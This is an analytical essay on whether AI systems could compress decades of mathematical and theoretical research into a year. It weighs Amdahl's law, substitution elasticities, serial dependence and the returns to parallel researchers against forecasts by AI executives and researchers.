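# Bottlenecks that could stop AI labour from compressing decades of theory into a year

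## The claim, and four things that could prevent it

Some AI researchers and company executives expect AI systems to do decades of human research in about a year. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Most current versions are about AI research itself or medicine. Theory is a narrower case that at first seems easier.

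Theory here means the fields whose results come mainly from reasoning, most obviously mathematics. It also includes theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can compute and how many steps they need. Learning theory is the mathematics of when a system that has learned from some examples will do well on new ones, and the theory of agents studies what it means for anything, human or machine, to hold beliefs, pursue goals and choose well. Philosophy belongs here too, though nobody can check a philosophical argument the way a computer can check a proof.

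None of these fields needs much equipment. Laboratory scientists spend much of their time waiting. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lists the waits: days or weeks for cell cultures and some chemical reactions, months for animal experiments, and years or even decades for studies on people. Data can also be scarce. Amodei says particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. A theorist mostly has to think, so if AI supplies much more thinking, it seems that much more theory should follow. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or high-energy physics.

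### How much compression people expect

We can compare the forecasts by their compression factor, the number of years of human-pace progress made per calendar year, so thirty years of theory in one year is a factor of 30. The factor measures time, so it doesn't reflect how impressive the progress is. Even if human theorists would have achieved less in the 2090s than in the 2030s, both decades count equally.

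Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out a detailed version of the claim in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, computing fleets could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million such researchers, and these could fit a human decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less computing, and on his figures a decade of it amounts to a gain of about 100,000-fold. He thought the tenfold speed-up was a conservative estimate. It has research effort rising about a million-fold but progress only tenfold, mainly because AI researchers need computing power for experiments, and the supply of that would not grow. Pure theory needs few experiments, so one might hope for a smaller gap between effort and progress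 there.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that if we can do a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month, the rate of progress will be quite different. A decade in a month would be a 120-fold speedup. Altman, too, was writing about AI research.

Amodei, writing about biology, guesses at 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, again a factor of about 10. He is "very skeptical" of 100 years in one year, yet open to 1,000 years in 5 to 10. Both imply a factor of 100 or more, but a fixed delay reconciles the two views. Some experiments have to run one after another because each builds on the last, and each takes a certain time however clever the experimenter is. Few results arrive until that delay has passed, and then a great many projects can finish in parallel. Over ten years the delay makes little difference to the total, but it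 might take up the whole of a single year.

It isn't obvious what this implies for theory. Amodei attributes the delay to things that nobody can deduce logically, and theorists work largely on things that can be deduced. But he gives serial dependence, where one discovery has to come before another, as a separate reason for doubting that 100 years of progress could fit into one. That doesn't depend on experiments, so it could also slow theory. Amodei thinks many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent of one another. Whether the same is true in theory is an open question, and how far theory can be compressed depends a good deal on the answer.

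MacAskill and Moorhouse also think it more likely than not that a century's progress will happen in a decade. Their examples of what a century contains include a fair amount of theory, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the theory of computation, game theory, and new theories of ethics and of justice. They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Later discoveries take more effort than earlier ones ("fishing out"), and researchers who work at the same time partly waste each other's effort ("stepping on toes"). Given both effects, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold over the decade, close to doubling every year, to produce a century's progress. They expect AI to increase research effort by far more than that.

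The forecast closest to theory itself comes from Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, he told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. His forecast is about AI's ability and doesn't address how fast theory would then advance.

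None of these people quite asserts that AI will do decades of theory in one year. The strong version of the claim comes from combining their forecasts of speedups of 10 times or more in fields slowed by experiments with the observation that theory has hardly any experiments. Two of the forecasters run AI companies, and Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, advise discounting such forecasts somewhat, since executives may be over-optimistic and gain from sounding bullish to investors. Still, the strong version is harder to dismiss since OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI agents had solved at least 372 long-standing mathematical problems within weeks (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026).

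### What depends on it

The practical stakes are clearest in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of this research is deep theory with no prospect of practical use for decades. People who expect very capable AI within a few years (who have "short timelines") may well conclude that such theory is a waste of time.

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that this doesn't follow. At some point AI systems, or researchers with AI assistants, will take over much of alignment research, and somebody will have to decide what they work on. A research agenda that people have already begun can serve as a prompt, even if it is hopelessly incomplete. Without one, people have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what is worth pursuing. People can also steer an AI better along a line of research they already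 understand. So partial progress is worth making now, even on problems that humans alone would need decades to finish, because AI could "take up the torch". Nesov had in mind agent foundations (the theory of agents, as alignment researchers practise it) and decision theory (the study of rational choice), as opposed to work on today's language models that could plausibly produce useful results soon. His argument does not depend on thinking long timelines are likely.

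The argument requires compression, but Nesov doesn't say how much. If AI speeds up the work by a factor of 30, it finishes a thirty-year agenda in a year. At a factor of 3 it needs ten years, and by then people will have spent most of a decade living with the systems they wanted the theory for. The argument therefore weakens if something holds the factor down.

I don't think it collapses, one might answer on Nesov's behalf, since a half-finished theory still gives an AI more direction than none. It also matters what does the holding down. Suppose the trouble is that results have to come in a fixed order. Then every step that people complete beforehand is one that AI need not take later, and early work gains in value even as the hope of finishing on time recedes. One reader made a related point in a reply to Nesov's post: the strategy relies on present work giving useful direction, especially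 if parallelism grows faster than serial speed. (Others object to the argument on different grounds; Charbel-Raphaël, for one, thinks short timelines cut the usefulness of such work by about a factor of 10.)

### Copies and speed

That reply depends on the difference between two ways of adding AI labour, the research work that AI systems do. A company can run more copies of a system, which is like hiring more researchers, or run each copy faster, so that each gets through more thought in a day. Computing power can be used for either, and to some extent a company can trade one for the other. Aschenbrenner estimated that by cutting back to 1 million copies, a company could raise their speed from about 5 times the human pace to about 100 times. Amodei assumed millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, which was roughly how fast models already read and wrote in 2024. They took a couple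 of seconds to read a page and perhaps twenty to write one.

For some work, adding researchers is interchangeable with speeding them up. A thousand researchers at normal speed and one at a thousand times normal speed will get through a thousand unrelated problems in about the same time. But if a theory would take one person thirty years of uninterrupted thought, with each step depending on the one before, a single AI at 100 times human speed would finish it in under four months, while a million copies at human speed would still need thirty years.

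AI labour can also become more able. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that in some fields exceptional researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, and a sufficiently able theorist might cover in one step what takes others ten. Gains in ability are harder to quantify than gains in copies or speed.

### Four possible limits

Serial dependence arises in theory when nobody can start on one result, or even state it, until another is in hand. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of results that must come in order. Such a chain is like a treasure hunt in which each clue lies at the spot the previous clue describes. Adding people hardly shortens the hunt, but moving faster does. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares has a toy model of this situation. Extra copies of an AI can still work on other chains at the same time, so how much serial dependence slows a field depends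 on whether the field is one long chain or many short ones.

The need for new concepts could also prevent this compression. Much research is search, which means trying many combinations of known ideas until one works, and Agrawal and colleagues see help with search as AI's main contribution to science. Someone trying thirty keys in a locked door would get in sooner with a helper who tries keys faster. But if the door slides, no key will open it, and someone has to think of pushing it sideways. In theoretical work, a new concept is a definition, or a way of framing a problem, that was not in use before and makes a whole class of problems tractable. Searching among existing ideas may never produce one, however much of it AI does. But finding new concepts may itself be search over a larger set of possibilities, in which case fast and plentiful AI labour would be well suited to it.

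AI could produce correct theory faster than people can absorb it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds two requirements. Solvers must establish that their solutions are correct, since otherwise the goal rewards wrong ones, and they must communicate the results so that the mathematical community understands them. Absorption consists of checking that a result is correct (verification), writing it up (exposition), and turning it into something people understand and can build on (digestion). This is the work of a research community more than of any one reader. AI systems might build on one another's results without waiting for human readers, in which case slow absorption would leave people behind without slowing the theory. But anyone who wants to act on a theory must either understand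 it first or take it on trust.

In mathematics, Lean does part of this work. It is a programming language, developed by Leonardo de Moura at Microsoft Research in 2013, in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer can check line by line, drawing on a shared library of definitions and theorems (Indian Express, *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, 2026). A proof that passes establishes the statement as written in Lean, even if no person has followed the argument. Tao observes on OpenAI's Academy site that most working mathematics is still written in ordinary prose with equations, and a proof can pass the check without improving its readers' understanding.

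Finally, AI may speed up most of a theorist's work but not all of it. A traveller who spends an hour getting to the airport and an hour in the air can't save more than an hour by taking a faster plane. The unautomated share is the fraction of research time that AI does not speed up, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows how much it limits the overall speed-up. In theoretical research, the unautomated share might include choosing which questions matter, or deciding whether an answer really addresses the original question. Aschenbrenner grants that if AI automates 70 percent of a job, the other 30 percent soon becomes the bottleneck. But he expected AI to take over the rest as well, with a delay of only a couple of years.

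## Models of partial automation: how much the unautomated share costs

In Aschenbrenner's example, where AI automates 70 percent of a job, the whole job can go at most about 3.3 times faster, even if the AI's part takes no time. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this kind of argument in 1967 about how much faster extra processors can make a computer.

### Amdahl's law

Take a piece of research that used to last a year. Let p be the share of that year that went on work AI can now do, and suppose AI does it s times faster. That part now takes p/s of a year, and the rest still takes 1 − p. The overall speed-up S is the old time divided by the new one:

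S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As the AI gets faster, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), so the ceiling depends only on the unautomated share. The ceiling is 10 when p is 0.9 and 20 when p is 0.95. With p at 0.95, an AI that is 50 times faster reduces a year of work to 0.05 + 0.019 = 0.069 of a year, a speed-up of about 14.5. The unautomated work, originally a twentieth of the total, then takes up 72 percent of the time. Doubling the AI's speed to 100 times would raise the speed-up only to 16.8.

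Fitting thirty years of theory into one requires the unautomated share of the work to be below 1/30, or 3.3 percent, however fast the AI is. In a 40-hour week, that is 80 minutes. If the AI works at 100 times human speed, the top of the range Amodei assumed, the limit falls to about 57 minutes. Few theorists could cut the time they now spend deciding what to work on and reading the results to an hour a week.

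The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if each unit of progress still needs the same amount of every kind of work. If researchers can do less slow work because they have so much fast work available, the ceiling rises.

### When one kind of work can stand in for another

Economists call the ease of such replacement the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ (sigma). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, explains it with shoes and margarine. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because a left shoe is no use without a right one, so doubling the supply of left shoes barely helps anyone. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity because plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other.

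For a researcher with two kinds of work, one of which AI speeds up, Kwa's formula (in the letters used above) is:

S = (p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p))^(1/(σ−1))

The formula assumes that the researcher divides time between the two kinds of work as well as possible, both before and after AI arrives. At σ = 0 it reduces to Amdahl's law. The exponent is undefined at σ = 1, but the formula approaches s^p as σ approaches 1.

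Suppose a theorist's work consists of proving things and choosing what to prove, and AI makes the proving 100 times faster. The middle columns give the overall speed-up if proving took half or nine-tenths of the theorist's time before AI. The last column gives the maximum speed-up in the nine-tenths case, if proving took no time.

| Elasticity | Half the time on proofs | Nine-tenths on proofs | Ceiling, nine-tenths |
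|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 2.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 27.7 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 63 | none |
| 2 | 50.5 | 90 | none |

So the same AI, in the same job, might double the theorist's output or multiply it by 50. At an elasticity of 0.5, the maximum gain in output is the square of the maximum under Amdahl's law. Suppose proofs no longer take any time for the theorist who spent half the week on them. The theorist can now spend twice as long choosing problems, which doubles output. Each choice also yields more, because a badly chosen problem wastes little time when attempts at it are instant, and this doubles output again. A 30-fold gain would then be possible with an unautomated share of up to 18 percent, or more than seven hours of the 40-hour week, instead of the 80 minutes Amdahl's law allows.

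### Jones's model of a research field

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) extends this to whole fields. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, treats research as a large set of tasks, each of which a person or a machine can do. The rate of progress depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how badly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. He measures the strength of these bottlenecks with a parameter θ (theta), and most of his examples use θ = −1, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5. In the model, a laboratory spends a fixed budget wherever it does the most good.

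In these examples, machines initially account for a third of research spending and do half the tasks. If the existing machines became infinitely productive but took over no new tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could improve only half of what the machines do (the rest is done by telescopes, buildings and so on), progress would be 1.44 times as fast. Automating human tasks makes a much bigger difference. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the tasks people now do could make progress up to 4 times as fast, and automating 90 percent could make it up to 225 times as fast.

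If 90 percent of the work is automated, Amdahl's law caps the speedup at a factor of 10. Jones's figure is higher partly because the budget moves towards the slow tasks, which squares the ceiling to 100, and partly because a third of spending already went to machines, which also become infinitely productive. Theorists use little equipment, so the comparable ceiling for theoretical work is closer to 100.

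Jones's formula also gives the share of tasks AI would have to take over to speed up his example field 30-fold. That share is about 73 percent of the tasks people now do if machines are infinitely productive, and about 82 percent if they become 100 times as productive as before. If they become only 10 times as productive, even complete automation speeds up the field only 22.5-fold. More productive machines can make up for automating fewer tasks up to a point, but the share of tasks automated matters more, which is also Jones's main conclusion.

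Much therefore depends on the value of θ. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated it in 2019 for hundreds of scientific and technological fields, and found it below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. They compared research teams made up of different people, so their figure describes how strong and weak colleagues combine. Applying it to a very fast AI working with a person who chooses its problems is a guess. Jones also makes a simpler argument from his own field, economics. Inverting one large matrix for a statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute. Our understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate, so other tasks must be holding it back.

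Kwa estimates the elasticity another way, from how much code Anthropic's staff produce. Anthropic reported that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and were useful only in fixed proportion to the rest of their work, they would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Lines of code are a poor measure, and Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Still, three-quarters of the new code would have to be padding, or not worth having, for strict Amdahl's law to fit the data. This evidence is about software, where researchers can always find a use for another program, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily for philosophy.

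Jones singles out pure mathematics as a field where nearly all the tasks are cognitive, so a superintelligent AI could "seemingly multiply progress enormously". He adds that gains may shrink later if ideas get harder to find as the field advances. This affects how much AI discovers in its tenth year, but it doesn't lower the compression factor in his model. Human theorists would have met the same harder problems later, so multiplying the effective research effort by 30 still divides the time to any given result by 30.

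### The novelty bottleneck

Jones takes the share of human tasks as given. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, tries to explain where that share comes from and why it doesn't disappear as projects get bigger. Liang models a task as a sequence of decisions, a certain fraction of which are novel, meaning that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person's effort has four parts: specification (telling the AI what is wanted), verification, correction, and decomposition (cutting the task into pieces the AI can handle).

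All four kinds of human work grow in proportion to the size of the task. The person has to make every novel decision, and a task twice as long contains twice as many. Verification means reading at least a fixed fraction of the output. For correction, Liang treats the AI's small errors as a random walk, in which each step strays slightly to one side or the other. To keep the AI within a given distance of the intended path, the person has to step in at regular intervals, so doubling the task doubles the interventions. Errors build up quickly, since an AI that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish 100 steps without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. For decomposition, Liang simply assumes a fixed amount of work per decision.

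Better AI reduces the effort per decision but leaves the proportionality alone. In one of Liang's simulations, where 30 percent of decisions were novel, a more capable AI cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, a unit being the effort of specifying one novel decision. Doubling the task still doubled the effort. (These simulations only play out the assumptions, as Liang says, and don't test them.)

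Proportional effort is compatible with a large compression factor. If AI cut the human effort per decision to a thirtieth of its former level, a thirty-year theory would take one year and a three-hundred-year theory would take ten. Liang's result rules out a factor that keeps growing as the theory gets larger. The size of the factor depends on the effort per decision, which Liang does not estimate for theory. The closest thing to an estimate is a remark about science in general that if 90 percent of the work is routine and 10 percent is a chain of insights, Amdahl's law allows a tenfold speed-up. That fits Amodei's guess of a century of biology in about a decade, but the 90 percent is only a supposition, so the fit isn't much evidence for either figure.

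Liang also models sharing the human part among more people. Every pair of colleagues must keep their work consistent, and the effort this takes rises with how much each of them produces. With the chosen numbers, AI that makes each person 10 times as productive shrinks the best team from 100 people to 18, and the project finishes only 1.8 times sooner, because the people spend so much of their time fitting the output together. The exact figure means little, since it depends on invented values for that effort, but the effect could easily occur in a large theory with many interlocking definitions.

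### Which assumptions carry the result

Liang admits that the proportionality is "essentially bookkeeping". It follows almost directly from assuming that the decisions are roughly independent, each needing its own small amount of instruction, and that a constant fraction of them is novel. The model also assumes that checking means reading the output, that the goals come from the person, and that the AI doesn't learn during the task. If the AI did learn, and novel decisions became steadily rarer as the work went on, specification might grow only with the logarithm of the task's size. Liang thought the model was most likely to fail in this way, though no system had shown this when the paper came out in March 2026.

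The independence assumption looks weak for much of mathematics. The single instruction "Prove or refute this conjecture" defines success however long the proof is. Liang accepts that human effort need not grow when someone has fully specified the goal and a machine can check the result. The problems that OpenAI's agents solved in 2026 come close to this case, since people had stated them years before.

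Machine-checked proofs remove the assumption that somebody has to read the output. In another of Liang's simulations, human effort falls from 1.05 units per decision when the AI can infer nothing about what the person wants to 0.06 when it correctly infers 99 percent of it. That is a factor of about 17, still well short of 30, and most of the remaining effort is checking. Without checking, the factor rises above 100. But a proof checker can't determine which theorem the person wanted, so the person still has to supply whatever the AI failed to infer.

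Liang's model excludes cases where the AI makes the novel decisions itself, because the goals then no longer come from the person. Liang also suggests that people will be needed for exploration wherever taste and judgment matter, because new results need either human judgment or some other trusted check, though AI might manage alone in mathematics.

Liang's model calls a decision "novel" when the AI can't tell what the person wants, whether or not the idea is new to the world. A mathematician who wants a proof rarely cares what its fortieth line says, so a very original proof might contain hardly any novel decisions in this sense. Liang concludes that adding more AI systems won't speed up new insights, but this assumes that insights must come one after another, which the arithmetic of human effort doesn't establish.

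### Working around the slow steps

The most common reply to Amdahl's law is that researchers don't have to keep doing the same mixture of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make this reply in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might improve itself to superintelligence within a few years. They consider the objection that if a task takes 10 percent of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up, progress can't go more than 10 times faster. In their example, AI is poor at carrying out experiments, which takes half the researchers' time, but superb at choosing them. Each experiment still takes as long to carry out, but if researchers learn three times as much from it, progress can at least triple, whereas the objection implies a limit of 2.

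Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same reasoning in their forecast for AI that can code better than any person. They suppose it makes coding about 100 times faster and estimate that AI software progress would then be about 5 times faster. Amdahl's law alone would give 5 only if coding had been about 80 percent of the work. They reach their estimate by considering how researchers could use abundant programming labour to save computing power, which would still be scarce. Researchers could give the most valuable project all the computing power for a while (Kokotajlo and Lifland guess a gain of 1.5 to 3 times), design smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they spoil a run. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the total "just a guess", and published a new model at the end of 2025.

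Something similar could happen in theoretical research. A mathematician might now spend weeks judging whether a conjecture is worth attacking, because the attack will take a year. If an AI can attempt a proof overnight, it makes more sense to try all the plausible conjectures and look at the ones where it succeeds. People could also drop some steps altogether. A theorist who works through a dozen special cases by hand to get a feel for a problem may not need to if the AI is going to solve it.

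People change their mix of work when AI arrives. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, points out that software engineers without AI would build less, or build differently. This also makes speed-ups harder to measure. In a 2026 survey of AI use at work, METR separates speed from value because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing without it. For example, a mathematician who settles a thousand conjectures overnight has not made a thousand times the usual progress if almost nobody wanted to know the answers.

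Steve Newman answered the substitution argument in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He argued that Kokotajlo and Lifland's example works because it treats progress as the number of experiments multiplied by their quality, so more of one always makes up for less of the other. Real AI research, he argued, consists of many different activities, and researchers won't find a way around every one that stays slow. He imagined 200 activities, each at least a thousandth of the work. If AI is little or no better than people at 10 of them, those 10 make up at least 1 percent of the work and limit the speed-up to 100. Engineers often run into Amdahl's law when trying to make a system just twice as fast, whereas AI 2027 has speed-ups reaching 2,000, which Newman called "pricing to perfection". He also thought AI would be fairly late to acquire the judgment to route work around its own weaknesses.

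In the discussion under Newman's post, a commenter imagined a billion digital copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed. The commenter argued that mathematics would surely advance more than 1,000 times faster, and that the variety of tasks wouldn't prevent this because the originals could already do or learn all of them. Newman then conceded that his use of Amdahl's law had rested mainly on a misunderstanding. He had taken AI 2027's "superhuman AI researcher" to be superhuman at what people with that job title do, leaving other work to humans. The definition was meant to cover all the work, which leaves no unautomated share.

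I think both sides were partly right. Amdahl's law puts no ceiling on an AI that can do everything a theorist does, and theory involves hardly any of the experiments that would slow such an AI down. Newman's objection still applies to the period before that, when AI does most of the work but not all of it, and he and his critics still disagreed about how long that period would last. His objection is also a reason not to extrapolate too far from the formulas with an elasticity of 0.5 or 1, because they keep the elasticity constant however lopsided the work becomes. In practice, researchers presumably find the easy substitutions first, and a speed-up of 30 would use up far more of them than a speed-up of 3.

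### Steps that might stay human

Choosing problems is the obvious candidate for work that stays unautomated. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April 2026 assessment that the acceleration from Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". But that assessment covers only one model, and Tsimerman expects AI to surpass people within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions. If he's right, people will keep choosing problems because they want answers they care about. This needn't take long, since a mathematician can name ten problems in a minute and now spends most of the time finding out which of them are within reach.

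Judging whether a result matters is harder to hand over to an AI, since what matters depends partly on what interests people. Liang closes by arguing that in truly new work, people don't know what they want until they have seen partial results. If so, they can't say what they want at the start and come back in a year, because somebody has to keep reacting to the results. This seems right for theory meant to answer a human puzzle, such as what makes a choice rational. It is less convincing for a lemma in the middle of a proof, because an AI can work out the lemma's importance from what it helps to prove. An AI that knew its readers well enough could also predict most of their reactions and ask only about the rest.

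Human approval is the clearest example of a step that people choose to keep. A theorem is true whether or not anyone approves it, and an AI could build on it immediately. People may still have excellent reasons to require approval, especially for a theory about whether AI systems are safe, where relying on an AI's word would assume what is in question. The delay depends on how much they require people to approve. Approving only the conclusions they mean to act on, and the definitions those conclusions use, might take very little time. If they instead approved every lemma before the AI went on to the next, and this took only a twentieth of the time the research used to take, the research could be compressed by a factor of at most 20.

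## Models of serial dependence: when more researchers do not shorten the chain

An AI that did all of a theorist's work and waited for nobody's approval would not be limited by Amdahl's law, but it might still have to wait for its own earlier results. How long it waits depends on how the results in a theory build on one another. Computer scientists have a simple way of describing such dependencies, which they use to work out how many processors a calculation can keep busy.

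### Work and depth

A theory can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each result and arrows for serial dependence, each running from a result to one that has to wait for it. Each dot is labelled with the time one researcher would need to find that result. The sum of these times is the total work, W. The serial depth, D, is the time needed to complete the longest chain of arrows. A thousand unrelated problems that take a year each have a W of 1,000 years and a D of one year. If each problem depended on the one before, W would stay the same but D would rise to 1,000 years.

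With P equally able researchers, the time T to finish the whole theory lies between two limits:

max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D

The lower limit holds because P people can do at most P years' work in a year, and because the work can't be finished before the longest chain is. For the upper limit, assume that no one sits idle while there is a result to start on. Periods when all P researchers are busy can't add up to more than W/P, since by then all the work would be done. When someone is idle, colleagues must already be working on every result that could be started, including the next one on the longest remaining chain. That chain therefore keeps getting shorter, so these periods can't add up to more than D.

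Adding copies of an AI raises P, which shrinks only W/P. Making each copy s times faster divides both W/P and D by s.

Any theory that people could finish in thirty years has a serial depth of at most thirty years, because finishing it includes completing its longest chain of dependent steps. Suppose AI copies could do every step as well as people and 30 times as fast. The same number of copies as human theorists could then follow the human schedule and finish in a year. So serial dependence can't, on its own, hold the compression factor below the AI's speed advantage over people, though it does limit how much extra copies can add.

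### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares gave a toy model of this in 2022, in an argument about how much calendar time alignment research had left. In the model, the research needs 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 unbroken years each.

Forty people could do all this in 25 years, with four taking one long piece each and the other 36 each completing five short ones. Adding more people, or even a million copies of an AI working at human speed, would not finish it sooner. Soares argued that if AI as capable as people were 26 years away, research that brought it two years closer would be fatal even if it also completed all 900 years of the divisible work, because only 24 years would remain for the long pieces.

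At 50 times human speed, the 25 years shrink to half a year if the four long pieces can run in parallel, as they must for 26 years to be enough in Soares's example. If each long piece depended on the one before, the work would take 100 years at human speed, however many copies worked on it, and two years at 50 times human speed.

How much the copies help also depends on how many people were already working on the problem. Ten researchers would take 100 years to complete Soares's programme, and adding copies at human speed could make it up to four times faster if the long pieces run side by side, but with forty researchers already in the field, the copies would not speed it up at all.

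Soares's real view was more complicated than the toy model, but it did have long unbroken stretches in it. One reason was that somebody may need years alone with a subject to rebuild its concepts. Another was that a field may have to wait for a new generation, trained in the old framework but young enough to drop it. AI needn't wait for anyone to grow up, so some of those 25 years may not be thinking time at all. (Whether a new copy of the same model would see the subject with fresh eyes is less clear.)

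One reader objected that Soares's examples all came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, whereas engineering speeds up greatly in wartime. The reply was that alignment is still at the theoretical stage, and that many engineers can work on it at once after someone finds the right framework. If anything, the objection supports Soares when the forecast is about theory, because it grants that theory is unusually serial. Another reader pointed out that nobody knows beforehand which work is serial, and that people may have to explore many directions in parallel to find out.

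### Chains that hardware cannot shorten

Soares assumed that the long pieces could not be divided. Tasks that look serial sometimes can be. Processors working in parallel can add 1,024 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the totals in pairs, and so on, although the task seems to need 1,023 additions in a row.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) distinguishes such tasks from ones with no known shortcut. It calls a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it in few layers, each using the output of the one before, without becoming impossibly wide. More exactly, for an input of length N, the width may grow no faster than a fixed power of N, and the number of layers no faster than a fixed power of log N. It calls every other problem inherently serial. A wider circuit can often solve a problem in fewer layers, but the width may then grow exponentially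 and soon exceed what any computer could provide.

In a companion essay, Liu and colleagues give the example of balls bouncing in a box. With one ball, a formula directly gives its position after ten seconds. With five balls, each collision depends on where the earlier collisions sent them, so a computer must work through the collisions in order.

They hypothesise that reasoning, decision-making and predicting changing systems need more steps in sequence, and that more parallel hardware isn't enough. They class answering mathematical questions as inherently serial. In support, they cite an experiment in which a language model did better by reasoning at length than by taking a majority vote among many short attempts with the same total number of tokens (the word fragments that such models read and write).

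The theory behind the hypothesis rests on an unproved conjecture that some problems a computer can solve in a reasonable number of steps are not parallel in this sense. Nearly all complexity theorists believe it, but Liu and colleagues note that the conjecture concerns the hardest cases of a problem. Cases that arise in practice may have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be easy to reach in parallel.

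A more serious problem for theory is that Liu and colleagues' hypothesis fits following a long calculation better than it fits having an idea. Finding a proof often means searching an enormous number of possibilities, and separate processors can search separate ones. Liu and colleagues accept that the amount of computing matters more than its order for problems of this sort. A serial chain also needn't take long, since a processor can do a million simple steps in a row in well under a second. The result makes it plausible that theory contains chains nobody can split into parallel work, but it doesn't establish whether one of Soares's pieces would take an AI 25 years or an afternoon.

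### Stacking, luck and thinking alike

Soares also observed that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". A good new researcher tends to bring a new approach, so the field gets another attempt at the problem, but the existing attempts go no faster.

A former academic replied that this was to be expected. In their experience, even among competent people interested in the same topic, only about 1 pair in 200 to 1 in 1,000 share an outlook and get on well enough to make each other more productive. If that is right, a group of ten probably has no such pair, because ten people make only 45 pairs. A much larger field would have less trouble, since 1,000 people make almost half a million pairs, of which at least about 500 should work well together. The former academic also thought research groups undervalued good managers.

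Adding researchers can save time even if they never help one another. Suppose a theorist has the same small chance each day of finding the key idea, and would take 25 years on average. If 100 such theorists work independently, the first will find it after three months on average. This can't happen in Soares's model, because each long piece takes 25 years no matter who does it. Copies could therefore help enormously if a piece of theory took so long because people were waiting for someone to get lucky, but they won't help if someone had to work through 25 years of necessary steps.

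Extra AI copies help only if they try different things. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery have still made only one. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks today's AI copies are less varied than a human team of the same size, though developers may eventually make them more varied by training them differently.

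### How much extra copies add

Economists usually allow for duplicated effort with an exponent. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a formula that Charles Jones (a different economist from Benjamin Jones, above) proposed in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

Here A is the level of technology, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate takes four times as many researchers.

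The forecast of a century's progress in a decade in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75. Some people in the debate over AI research prefer about 0.4, and a few have defended 0.2. The choice makes a large difference:

| λ | Effect of 50 times more researchers | Increase in researchers needed for 30 times the progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 18.8 times | 93 times |
| 0.4 | 4.8 times | about 4,900 times |
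| 0.2 | 2.2 times | 24 million times |

One participant in that debate found the low values hard to believe. At 0.4, a thousand average researchers would achieve no more than one average researcher working 16 times as fast. But they found 0.4 quite plausible for enlarging a company that is already large, which suggests the exponent falls as a workforce grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that this could happen because a growing population of AI researchers would take on the most easily divided tasks first.

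With any fixed exponent, enough researchers can deliver any speed-up. Even at a λ of 0.4, a million times more researchers would make progress 250 times faster. The work-and-depth bound rules out such unlimited speed-ups, and Trammell thinks they're implausible too. He writes that a robot factory's productivity would not double within ten minutes, however many of today's engineers joined it. They would have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

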